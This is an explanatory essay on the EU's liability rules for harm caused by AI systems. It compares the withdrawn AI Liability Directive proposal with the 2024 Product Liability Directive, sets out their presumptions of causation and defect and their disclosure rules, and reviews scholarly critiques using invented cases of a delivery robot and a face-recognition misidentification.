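# Do presumptions of causation help people harmed by opaque AI? The scholarly critiques of the European rules

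## How the European presumptions work

A presumption of causation requires a court to treat one event as the cause of another once the person suing has proved certain other facts. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two laws that use such presumptions to help people harmed by AI systems. The first covered claims based on fault, meaning breach of a duty of care plus any further element, such as negligence, that national law requires. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. The second covered defective products and became the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Both were drafted as directives, which are EU laws that require each member state to change its own law to match.

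Legal scholars have questioned the two proposals since they appeared, and four names come up repeatedly. Philipp Hacker teaches law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). Gerhard Wagner holds a chair in private law, business law and economics at Humboldt University Berlin. He advised the German parliament on its implementing bill in an expert opinion, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Gerald Spindler of the University of Göttingen wrote on liability for software and online services. Martin Ebers is professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia.

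### The chain from breach to damage

The claimant, the person suing for compensation for harm they say an AI system caused, ordinarily has to prove every element of the claim. This follows from the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses if a fact stays unproved. The standard of proof, which differs from country to country, is a separate rule that sets how sure the court must be before it treats a fact as proved.

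Take an invented case. A courier company runs a delivery robot, and the manufacturer's instructions limit the robot to a mapped district. The company sends it outside that district, where it steers into a cyclist, who breaks her leg. If she sues the company for fault, her case has to follow this chain:

breach of duty → output → damage

The breach is the company's decision to ignore the instructions. The output, which is whatever the AI system produced or failed to produce, is the steering command. The damage is the broken leg. If a careless human courier had ridden into her, she would have had to prove only that the carelessness caused the injury. Because a robot hit her, she has to prove two causal links, one from the breach to the output and one from the output to the damage.

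If anyone saw the collision, the cyclist can easily connect the steering command to her broken leg, but connecting the breach to the steering command is much harder. She has to show that the unfamiliar street made a difference, and that the robot would not have swerved in the same way at home. She would want to know what its cameras registered and how its software responded. But the company or the manufacturer holds the logs and test records, and the software may be opaque, so that even an engineer struggles to find out why it produced a given output (the "black box" problem). In the explanation to its fault proposal, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission warned that proof in such cases may be "excessively difficult, if not impossible". Scholars dispute how much of this difficulty comes from opacity.

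The Commission chose a rebuttable presumption, which requires the court to accept a fact once certain conditions are shown, unless the defendant disproves it. It also considered stronger tools. Under a full reversal of the burden of proof, the defendant would have to disprove the contested fact without the claimant first meeting any conditions. The Commission rejected this because it feared hampering innovation, and it left the question of strict liability, which requires no fault, to a later review.

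### The AI Liability Directive proposal

Businesses as well as individuals could have relied on the fault proposal, for any type of damage that national law compensates, including harm from discrimination. The proposal left the definition of fault and the standard of proof to each country. It excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision. The European Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so proof is no harder than in a case without AI. The rules would probably not have covered a doctor who reads a risk score and then decides on a treatment.

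Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to hand over evidence. High-risk systems are those in the categories on which the EU AI Act, the Union's general AI regulation, places its strictest duties. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the user is the person or organisation that puts it to use. The Commission limited these disclosure orders to high-risk systems because the AI Act already requires companies to keep records on them, and the Commission did not want to push other companies into keeping the same records.

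The applicant had to present facts and evidence that made a claim plausible. Someone who had not yet sued could also apply, but only after the company had refused a direct request. During a lawsuit, the court could order a third party to disclose evidence only if the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. Judges had to limit every order to what was necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

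Under Article 3(5), if a defendant disobeyed a court order for evidence, the court had to presume the breach of the duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove. If the courier company withheld the robot's location log after an order, the court would presume that the company had broken its duty to keep the robot inside the district. The company could rebut this presumption. A refusal before any court order did not trigger it, and neither did a refusal by a third party, since a third party cannot lose the case.

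**The presumed link (Article 4(1)).** The central rule had three conditions:

1. The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it because of a disobeyed order. The fault must consist in breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the output.
3. The claimant has proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

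If all three conditions were met, the court had to presume only that the fault caused the output. The claimant still had to prove the breach and show that the output caused the damage. Much of the later criticism starts with these two burdens.

The Commission illustrated the conditions with two breaches. In the first, a provider fails to file documents with an authority. No presumption follows, because filing does not directly protect anyone from physical injury and would probably not have changed what the system did. In the second, someone breaches a duty to keep the system within a set area, and the damage happens outside that area. This breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The cyclist's case is of the second kind.

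**Adjustments for the system and the defendant (Article 4(2) to 4(6)).** Against the provider of a high-risk system, only five breaches of the AI Act would have counted: poor-quality training data; insufficient transparency; a design that does not allow effective human oversight; inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity; and failure to correct or recall a non-compliant system immediately. The court would have had to consider the provider's risk management when judging compliance. Against the user of such a system, the claimant could have relied on proof that the user ignored the instructions, failed to monitor or suspend the system where appropriate, or gave it input data irrelevant to its purpose.

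Whether the presumption applied also depended on the type of system. For a high-risk system, it applied unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For any other system, it applied only if the court found that proving the link would be excessively difficult. The Commission expected the AI Act's documentation duties to make some high-risk cases provable without the presumption, and hoped that defendants would disclose more to avoid it.

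The presumption would have applied to a person using an AI system outside any professional activity only if they had materially interfered with its operating conditions, or had been obliged and able to set those conditions and had failed to do so. For example, it would not have applied to someone who only bought a robot mower and switched it on.

**Rebuttal (Article 4(7)).** The defendant could disprove the presumed link, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The courier company might produce tests in which the robot made the same swerve on a street inside its district.

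### The Product Liability Directive of 2024

If the cyclist sues the robot's manufacturer over a defective product, liability does not depend on whether anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability directive and expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide this, they must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The causal chain is shorter here, running from defect to damage, but Article 10(1) keeps the ordinary starting point that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link.

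The shorter chain applies to fewer claims. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. An applicant who loses a loan because of a discriminatory credit score has no claim under this directive, though she might have had one under the withdrawn directive.

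**Disclosure (Article 9).** As under Article 3 of the fault proposal, the claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, whatever the AI system's risk category. The rule is otherwise narrower than Article 3, because claimants can obtain evidence only from the defendant and only once proceedings have begun, although countries with their own rules on pre-trial disclosure may keep them. A defendant who shows a need for evidence can also obtain it from the claimant. Courts must weigh necessity, proportionality and trade secrets, and may require a party to present its material in an easily understandable form.

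**Presumed defect (Article 10(2)).** A court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9.
- The claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

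The sanction for non-disclosure is heavier here than in the fault proposal, because the court presumes the defect itself, whereas the proposal would have had it presume only a breach of the particular duty to which the evidence related. A robot driving at full speed into a parked van in daylight would plausibly count as a malfunction. A robot misjudging a cyclist in heavy traffic is a less clear case, because a careful human might have made the same mistake.

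**Presumed causation (Article 10(3)).** Once the product's defectiveness is established, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For example, a collision is typically consistent with a fault in the robot's obstacle detection. The wording leaves open whether a defect that the court has presumed counts as "established". If it does, a manufacturer that withholds evidence could face both a presumed defect and presumed causation.

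The excessive-difficulty presumption in Article 10(4) is the rule most relevant to opaque AI. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold despite the disclosure of evidence. First, the claimant must face excessive difficulties of proof, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. Second, the claimant must still demonstrate that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "likely".

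**Rebuttal (Article 10(5)).** The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. A manufacturer that fails to do so still has defences under Article 11. For instance, it is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may, within limits, remove that defence.

Most of the critics wrote about the 2022 product liability proposal, in which these rules sat one article earlier:

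| Rule | 2022 product liability proposal | Product Liability Directive of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evidence | Article 8 | Article 9 |
| Claimant's burden of proof | Article 9(1) | Article 10(1) |
| Presumed defect | Article 9(2) | Article 10(2) |
| Presumed causation for typical damage | Article 9(3) | Article 10(3) |
| Excessive-difficulty presumption | Article 9(4) | Article 10(4) |
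| Rebuttal | Article 9(5) | Article 10(5) |

### What became of the two texts

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the AI Liability Directive proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after the AI summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects had looked poor before then. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), in the Official Journal on 6 October.

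Poland, which chaired the Council of member states in the first half of 2025, wanted to keep working on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the file. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reported that resistance from lawmakers and several governments failed to save it. In February 2025, the Commission left open the possibility of other proposals or approaches, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation.

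Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defended the withdrawal by saying that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported. In 2022 the Commission had cited fragmentation as a reason to adopt the directive. Virkkunen's point has some merit, since the proposal set only a minimum and countries could have kept rules more generous to claimants. But without the directive there is no common minimum for fault claims over AI, and claimants depend on whatever help national law offers.

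The product liability text passed more smoothly, apart from an error over dates. As first published, it applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive still covered products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December itself. A correction of 7 May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", but the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the older version.

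The cut-off matters for claimants because the 1985 directive has no counterpart to the disclosure rule or to any of the presumptions. BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a briefing from the German medical technology association, likewise notes that Germany's bill leaves products marketed up to and including 8 December 2026 under the old Act. Someone injured in 2028 by a robot sold in 2025 will therefore have to prove defect and causation without the new disclosure rule or presumptions.

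Germany took longer than planned to pass its law. The government's bill, dated 25 February 2026, rewrites the country's Product Liability Act of 1989, and in April BVMed still expected parliament to finish by the end of May. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the vote in the Bundestag, the lower house, was set for 8 October. The Bundestag passed the law that month, and the new rules apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). The German chambers of industry and commerce (DIHK) objected in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the bill's disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and invite fishing for evidence. The government had little room to change these rules, because the directive forbids member states from adopting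 stricter or more lenient ones unless it provides otherwise.

Austria is late in implementing the directive. Consultation on its draft closed on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The delay could hurt claimants, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Austria legislates, an injured person there cannot invoke the presumptions directly against a manufacturer, and can only ask the court to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

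Published judgments should show over time how courts apply terms such as "excessive difficulties" and "likely". Under Article 19, member states must publish final judgments of their appeal and highest courts in product liability cases, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The database will not include settlements or cases that end at first instance. The Commission must also evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that, covering costs and benefits, a comparison with other OECD countries and the availability of insurance. Four years is a short time for a new product to cause harm and for the resulting lawsuit to pass through an appeal, so the Commission may have few judgments on AI to draw on in its first evaluation. The withdrawn proposal would have required the Commission to carry out a more targeted review of whether the presumptions were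 working and whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault.

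## What claimants must still prove

In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2023) uses an invented case to test the two proposals of 2022, which he judges a "half-hearted approach". Security cameras film a bank robber at a moment when she is unmasked, and the bank's face recognition software wrongly identifies a customer, Ms Smith, as the likely robber. The match automatically freezes her assets at the bank. She misses payments, owes penalties on her credit line and loses her home, and the error is discovered only weeks later. Women appeared in just 25% of the software's training images, and both the bank and the developer, SmartView, knew this.

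Ms Smith cannot show that the training images were skewed unless someone gives her access to them. Even with access, she would struggle to show that the skew led to the match, because a system trained on a balanced set also makes mistakes and might have made this one. The two proposals would have divided the work of proof like this:

| Claim | What Ms Smith must prove | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
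| Against SmartView, for fault | SmartView broke the AI Act's rules on training data, with any negligence that national law requires; the match caused her losses | The skewed data caused the match |
| Against the bank, for fault | The bank broke a duty of its own, such as having competent staff oversee the system; the match caused her losses | The missing oversight caused the match |
| Against SmartView, for a defective product | The software was defective, or facts that oblige the court to presume a defect; she suffered damage of a kind the law covers | The defect caused the damage, if such damage is typical of the defect |
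| Against the bank, for a defective product | No claim, unless the bank substantially modified the software and so counts as its manufacturer | Nothing |

In both fault claims, the court would also have had to find it reasonably likely that the breach influenced the match.

### Proving fault

Wagner's *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) finds that the presumption supplied only one element of a fault claim, the causal link between the defendant's breach and the AI system's output. The claimant still had to prove the rest unless national law eased that burden. The only shortcut was what Wagner calls a "cascade". If a defendant defied a disclosure order, the court would presume a breach, which could then trigger the presumption of causation. Hacker doubts that many defendants would defy such an order, since disclosing something is safer than facing a presumption.

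Of the elements Ms Smith must still prove, the link from the match to her losses is the easiest. She knows what happened to her accounts, and proving it is no harder than it would be with an ordinary machine. Proving the breach is hard. Hacker calls it a "tremendous challenge" for end users to show fault in the training of a complex system. To show that SmartView broke the data rules, someone has to work out whether the training set was relevant, representative, complete and free of errors, which even a specialist can judge only after going through it. Ms Smith has one striking figure to point to, but many claimants would have only a suspicion that something was wrong with the data.

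The product liability proposal let a court presume a defect from an obvious malfunction or from the breach of a mandatory safety requirement. As a modest fix, Hacker proposed that the same facts also raise a presumption of fault.

A drafting error in the presumption weakens the claim against the bank. The bank's breach is that nobody checked the match before the freeze took effect. But a human check comes after the software's output and cannot change it. If the court presumes that the missing check caused the match, the bank can easily answer that the software would have named Ms Smith whether or not anyone checked. She needs a presumption that the missing check caused the *damage*, because an attentive employee might have compared the two faces and left her accounts alone.

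The same flaw affects the provider's duty to design a system that people can oversee. Hacker adds that it often affects the duty of transparency too, since some explanations reach the user only after the output. Breaches of these duties are two of the five that counted against providers. Hacker finds it far-fetched to get around this by arguing that earlier checks would have revealed that the software did badly with women and led SmartView to retrain it. A court might have done better to treat the automatic freeze as the output, since a check could have come before it. That would not have helped where an employee reads the match and then orders the freeze, which is the kind of case the Commission wanted to exclude altogether. Hacker objects to that exclusion too. He argues that, because nobody has settled what proper oversight requires, bad oversight can be as hard to link to the damage as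 bad data.

The choice of breaches troubled Wagner more. The list for providers of high-risk systems was closed, so national courts could not have added duties for the systems that the AI Act treats as most dangerous. It left out the duty to run a risk management system and the practices that the AI Act bans. Oddly, the list for users seemed to be open. Wagner conceded that the duty to ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity was probably broad enough to cover what tort law already expects of a manufacturer, so the list for providers may have left out less than it seemed to.

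He expected the presumption to help little in claims against users. Users who follow the instructions, do not misuse the system and feed it suitable data have done nearly everything the AI Act requires of them, and a presumption of causation does not help a claimant who cannot show a breach.

Wagner also asked what the fault proposal added to the reform of product liability. The "provider" in the fault proposal was the "manufacturer" in the product rules, which already gave claimants comparable help for personal injury and damage to private property. Even a user who tampered with a system would often have become liable as its manufacturer. That left the fault proposal to help with claims over commercial property, rights of personality (such as reputation and privacy) and purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from any injury or damage to property. He rated the proposal's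 practical significance as "some, but not too much". The Commission has withdrawn the proposal, so EU law offers none of these presumptions for those three kinds of claim.

### Proving a defect

Product liability is supposed to spare claimants from having to prove fault, and for some defects it does. If one bottle in a batch has a crack, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. But copies of software are normally identical, so the complaint is usually that the design itself was not safe enough, and the court needs a standard for judging that. Wagner rejects public expectations as the standard, because most people expect safety without having thought about what it costs. The court instead has to compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent.

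This is very close to asking whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably. Hacker concludes that anyone who proves a design defect or an inadequate warning has in effect proved a breach of duty, and that most AI cases will be of these two types. Wagner calls the defect requirement another way of saying that the manufacturer breached its duty of care. Martin Ebers largely agrees in his chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025). Ms Smith does not have to show that anyone at SmartView was personally to blame, but she still has to show that SmartView could reasonably have trained the software on a better set of images, which she would also try to show in a negligence claim.

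The presumptions of defect therefore matter a great deal, and the most promising for her is the one for an obvious malfunction. The Commission's example was an exploding glass bottle. Hacker thinks that naming the wrong person is just as evident an error, and he draws a broader distinction between systems that classify and systems that score. A classifier puts an input into a category, such as "dog" or "Ms Smith", and an outsider can often check whether the category is right. A scoring system produces a credit rating, an insurance price or a prediction of job performance, for example. Usually there is no true score to compare the result with, which is why people built the system. A claimant who thinks her rating is too low will find it hard to show any error, let alone an obvious one.

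The distinction is useful, but assigning someone to the wrong category is not always a malfunction. Wagner reads this presumption as aimed at products whose behaviour differs from what was "actually" intended in their software. A developer could argue that a face recognition system with a known error rate is working normally when it makes such an error. Hacker anticipates that SmartView might argue similarly in rebuttal, saying that even a near-perfect system could have picked out Ms Smith. He wants courts to reject this argument, because almost every machine learning system makes some errors and the presumption of causation would otherwise be worthless. The adopted directive does not settle the point.

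Scores about loans and jobs mostly cause financial harm, which the directive does not cover. The difficulty with scoring will matter more for systems that calculate a quantity and can injure someone. If an insulin pump calculates a dose ten times too high, it has plainly malfunctioned, but a competent doctor might have chosen a dose that is only slightly too high.

Even if the court presumes a defect, Ms Smith must still show causation, which the court presumes only for an "established" defect. Hacker argues that a presumed defect must count as established, because otherwise claimants would have to prove the defect after all to benefit from the presumption of causation. He notes that Gerald Spindler reads the word more narrowly. On a narrow reading, a claimant who relied on an obvious malfunction would have to prove causation separately or use the excessive-difficulty presumption. The adopted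 text kept the word, so the disagreement remains.

Unless the ordeal left Ms Smith with a medically recognised psychological injury, she would have had no product liability claim against SmartView under the 2022 proposal, and she has none under the adopted directive. Hacker points out that the proposal left out purely financial loss, and her eviction costs and late-payment penalties are purely financial. The bank froze her money but did not destroy it. This is a reason to doubt his conclusion, a few pages earlier, that she has "several highly promising routes" to compensation from SmartView.

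The exclusion of purely financial loss would affect many other claimants. Hacker observes that AI systems for hiring, credit scoring and insurance pricing typically cause direct financial loss, and he warns that the liability rules could be a "paper tiger" in the field they were written for. Ebers searched a public database of AI incidents and found cases that the adopted directive does not cover, including a chatbot that gave wrong tax advice, a company that sold more than 6,000 incorrect reports about job seekers, and automated trades that cost investors $20 million. A serious argument for the exclusion is that liability for purely financial loss is hard to contain. Hacker lists Wagner among those who oppose covering such loss, and accepts that this worry is justified.

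Without the fault proposal, Ms Smith must rely on national law for her claims against both companies. Germany treats the breach of a statute that protects the injured person as a wrong in itself, and Wagner thinks some rules of the AI Act could count as such statutes. She would still have to prove the breach and both causal links, with whatever help German law gives her. As the bank's customer, she may also have a claim in contract, which neither proposal addressed.

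### Using a breach of the AI Act

For people whose injuries the directive does cover, a breach of the AI Act may be the best basis for a claim. Ebers asks whether it could support a follow-on claim like those in competition law. When the European Commission has found that companies ran a cartel, a national court hearing a claim for damages may not contradict the finding, so the victim does not have to prove that the cartel existed. Ebers concludes that there is no equivalent for AI. Even if a supervisory authority decides that a manufacturer broke the AI Act, the civil court must still judge for itself whether the product was defective.

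The authority's decision can still help claimants. Courts must take recalls and other official interventions into account, although under the directive's preamble these do not by themselves create a presumption of defect. Ebers would treat them as prima facie evidence, which is enough to prove a point unless the other side casts doubt on it. Manufacturers might do so by showing that the authority overlooked something, or that they recalled the product themselves on a mere suspicion. Ebers gives the same weight to a breach of the technical standards that European bodies write to spell out the AI Act's general requirements. Meeting those standards does not prove that a product is safe, since people may be entitled to expect more safety than the standards require.

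Proof that the manufacturer broke the AI Act can trigger the presumption of defect in Article 10(2)(b) if the rule it broke protects against the damage that occurred. Ebers counts among these rules the requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, event logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. He excludes a missing CE mark, declaration of conformity or technical file, because missing paperwork does not injure anyone. He also excludes rules on how people use a system rather than how the manufacturer builds it.

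This list is better for claimants than the closed one in the fault proposal. It includes the risk-management duty that Wagner found missing there. For claims against manufacturers, it also removes the problem Hacker raised about oversight, because product liability connects the defect directly to the damage. Suppose the delivery robot's design gives the operator no effective way to stop it. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the steering command would have been the same with a stop button, since the button might have saved the cyclist's leg.

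The claimant still has to prove the breach, and Ebers reads the directive as requiring full proof. He admits that this will be difficult, since outsiders rarely know what a manufacturer did to comply. To ease the difficulty, he relies on disclosure and on the principle that national courts may not make rights under EU law practically impossible to enforce. Overall, he expects people injured by defective AI to find it much easier to obtain compensation than under the 1985 rules. That seems right for a claimant who can point to an authority's investigation of the same product. But someone who is the first to be hurt, or whose case no authority has taken up, has to build the proof from the manufacturer's own files.

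### Rival remedies

Hacker and Wagner agree that a defect mostly amounts to a breach of duty, but they disagree about what to do about it. Hacker would drop the question of breach for some systems. He separates AI that should harm nobody when it works properly, such as a self-driving car or a diagnostic tool, from AI that disadvantages some people even when it works perfectly, such as software that ranks job applicants. As a rough test, he suggests placing a system in the second group if, say, more than 20% of its outputs in a given use would cause damage even with perfect predictions.

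Hacker would make developers and professional users strictly liable for high-risk systems that should harm nobody, so the victim would have to prove only that the system caused the damage. He argues that this saves courts a costly inquiry and makes companies bear the full cost of the harm, so that they also consider how widely to use a system. He would cap the damages and subsidise insurance for small companies.

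Strict liability would make no sense for a ranking system, because every unsuccessful applicant could sue. For these systems, Hacker wants courts to presume a defect or fault as well as causation, and to let the company rebut the presumptions by disclosing its training data and fairness measurements. The same presumptions would apply to AI outside the high-risk category and, for the first three years after a product's launch, to small and medium-sized companies. Consumers would be liable only for proven fault. Hacker would treat some uses of face recognition like ranking systems, since a correct match can lead to a justified arrest. Even if Ms Smith's case were one of these, SmartView would have to explain away the 25%.

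Spindler's position is less clear. Hacker lists him among the scholars who, before the Commission acted, called for easing the burden of proof on both fault and causation. Hacker also cites Spindler's earlier work in support of a cap on strict liability and lighter rules for smaller companies. Spindler therefore seems open to stricter liability within limits, though the evidence for this is Hacker's footnotes.

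Wagner calls the product liability reform "an impressive achievement" and doubts that Europe needed a second directive. He most sharply criticizes a 2020 European Parliament proposal that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. In his view, liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. A passenger in a self-driving car has no more control over it than a passenger on a bus, while the manufacturer designs the software and keeps updating it. Strict liability might persuade owners to use their cars less, but a manufacturer that bears the cost of accidents can also discourage use by charging according to it. Operators would remain liable for negligence and under existing strict liability rules, such as those for keepers of motor vehicles.

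The argument is persuasive for cars, where the operator has little left to decide, but less so for the bank. Although the bank could not have corrected SmartView's software, it chose to let a match freeze a customer's assets without anyone comparing the two faces, and it knew about the training data when it did so. Those facts may well amount to negligence, so Ms Smith might win without strict liability, but she would first have to find out about them.

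## Whether claimants can use the evidence they obtain

Suppose the injured cyclist sues the delivery robot's manufacturer under the 2024 Product Liability Directive. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence she needs: the robot's logs from the day of the collision, its test records and the data used to train its software. Article 9 lets her ask for this evidence, but she can still fail at any point between filing the lawsuit and explaining the evidence to a judge.

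### Getting the court to order disclosure

A claimant first needs some reason to suspect an AI system. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, call the lack of this knowledge the "information gap". Someone refused a loan may not know that the bank used an algorithm, and a woman who is never shown an advertisement for a better-paid job does not know that she missed it. They were criticising the withdrawn fault proposal, and the adopted directive does not cover such losses. The gap can still matter for physical injuries. Unlike the cyclist, who saw the robot, a patient who receives the wrong treatment may never learn that software suggested it.

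The next obstacle is the cost of filing. Claimants can use Article 9 only in a lawsuit that has already begun, and Hacker notes that many countries charge court fees and require a deposit at that stage. He expected a separate application for disclosure to be much cheaper, and wanted the product liability rules to allow one. Claimants who found nothing useful could then have dropped the matter without suing. The adopted law leaves pre-trial disclosure to each country, so where national law does not provide it, the cyclist must commit money before she sees any documents.

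The claimant must then present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Hacker accepts that companies need some protection from vexatious lawsuits, but he warns that discrimination law shows how hard such a threshold can be to meet. Under the EU's non-discrimination directives, a claimant who presents facts suggesting discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, but even collecting those facts often overwhelms people. The EU's Court of Justice gave them only modest help in *Meister*, where it held that claimants have no right to information from the other side, although a refusal to provide it can count in their favour.

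The comparison is imperfect, because claimants in discrimination cases have to assemble their facts without access to the defendant's files, while under Article 9 a similar showing gives claimants that access. Physical injuries are also easier to notice than unequal treatment. Hacker expects Ms Smith to pass the test, since the software plainly named the wrong person. Claimants are more likely to fail it when the harm has several possible causes, as when a patient's condition worsens after a doctor follows a diagnostic tool's advice. Ziosi and colleagues add that the fault proposal never defined "plausible", so a defendant who knew the system well could argue that the claim was implausible. The adopted directive does not define the word either.

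Hacker would have required claimants to show only that they suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. He would have kept the plausibility test for the defendant's competitors, who might sue to obtain trade secrets. The legislators kept the test for everyone. A lower threshold would have carried less risk of such suits under the adopted directive than under the fault proposal, which would have let businesses claim. The directive gives only individuals a right to compensation, though an insurer, for example, can take over an individual's claim.

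Even claimants with a plausible claim can obtain only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and an outsider can hardly check what that includes. If a company never kept logs, it has none to disclose. Hacker wanted the duty to cover records that the law required the defendant to keep, even if the defendant had to create them for the lawsuit. The adopted wording does not go that far. But according to the directive's preamble, in the text that the Council of the EU issued before signature, a court should presume a defect if the product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. This helps a claimant whose robot had no recorder, but only if some law required one. Hacker notes that the AI Act does not require such records for AI outside the high-risk category.

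### Trade secrets and American-style discovery

The manufacturer will probably object that its software and training data are trade secrets. The court must weigh that secrecy against the claimant's interests, and can still order disclosure under protective conditions. The preamble lists restricted access to documents, hearings with a limited audience, and redacted documents or transcripts as possible protections. The court should also consider the claimant's right to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

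Wagner thinks the 2022 version of these rules struck "an adequate balance" between disclosure and confidentiality, and he sees no need for more detailed guidance on how to weigh the two. He favours *in camera* procedures, in which only the judges and the other side's lawyers or experts see the secret material, under a duty of confidentiality. Ziosi and colleagues, however, fear that defendants will withhold information on vague claims of confidentiality, and that claimants will struggle to show that they need a document before they know what is in it.

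Wagner's solution protects both sides' interests better than a refusal would, but the claimant herself does not see the evidence, a drawback he partly acknowledges. She cannot show it to a friend who writes software or discuss it with other injured people. She needs a lawyer or expert who is allowed to see it and can understand it.

Some scholars have worried about the opposite risk, that claimants will obtain too much evidence. In American pre-trial discovery, each side can demand broad categories of documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial. The expense can push a defendant into settling a weak claim. Wagner calls the fear that the product liability proposal would bring this system to Europe "unfounded". His reasons, which he gives when discussing the parallel rule in the fault proposal, are that claimants must first make their claim plausible and that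 in most of Europe the loser pays the winner's legal costs, which makes it risky to sue merely to extract a settlement. He notes that Spindler disagrees.

Spindler argued that claimants should receive less, but Hacker also cites him in support of extending disclosure to records that the defendant should legally have kept. Hacker himself stands between the two. He says the fault proposal's procedure resembles American discovery but differs from it significantly, and he still sees a danger that parties will use disclosure to obtain trade secrets or pressure financially weaker companies. He suggests that European guidelines draw on American experience with protective orders, which let a court exempt a trade secret from disclosure or specify how it may be disclosed.

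Wagner's argument is stronger under the adopted text. Article 9 covers only relevant evidence, limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and gives no right to question witnesses before trial. Under the preamble, courts should avoid "non-specific searches" for irrelevant information, but national law decides how specific a request must be. A strict national rule would reassure those who fear speculative requests for evidence, such as the German chambers of commerce, but it would disadvantage the cyclist. She does not know how the manufacturer organises its tests or names its files, so she can hardly ask for a particular one.

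### Reading what arrives

The Commission designed disclosure under the fault proposal around the documents that the AI Act requires companies to keep on high-risk systems. Hacker sees this reliance on the documents as both an advantage and a significant weakness. Companies write them for readers with technical knowledge, such as developers, consultants and regulators, but in a lawsuit the readers are an injured person, her lawyer and a judge. Ziosi and colleagues describe the AI Act's requirements as technical in nature and legal in form, so a reader needs both technical and legal training to tell whether a company complied.

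The quantity of material can be as much of a problem as its difficulty. A court presumes a defect if the defendant discloses nothing, but the defendant can avoid that presumption by disclosing a great deal of material, none of which the claimant may be able to use. Hacker warns that defendants therefore have "a significant incentive to overwhelm claimants" with inconclusive data. The robot's manufacturer might hand over months of raw sensor readings, in which the few seconds before the collision are difficult to find and even more difficult to interpret.

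Hacker proposed requiring information that laypeople can understand, in addition to the AI Act documents. By laypeople he meant lawyers with experience in IT law, a realistic standard because few injured people would read the material themselves. The legislators moved some way towards this. Article 9(6) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which was not in the 2022 proposal, lets a court require evidence "in an easily accessible and easily understandable manner". Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, a legal commentary, predicts that this power will be useful for complex digital products.

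The paragraph has several limits:

- The court has a power to require clear presentation, and the defendant has no duty to provide it unasked.
- The claimant must give reasons for requesting it, unless the court acts on its own initiative in accordance with national law.
- The court must find the presentation proportionate "in terms of costs and effort" for the party that has to prepare it.
- The text does not define "easily understandable" or specify whether the reader is the claimant, an IT lawyer or a judge.

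The IADC, an association of defence lawyers, expects extensive litigation over the vague standard. That would work against the rule's aim of making claims easier to bring, because every dispute over a confusing file takes up the claimant's time and adds to their legal fees.

A defendant asked to explain evidence against itself also has a reason to leave out damaging results. A short summary of the robot's test results may be easy to read because it omits the tests that went badly. The cyclist would also want the raw records and someone able to compare them with the summary. A clear summary can reduce an expert's work, but the cyclist would be unwise to rely on it alone.

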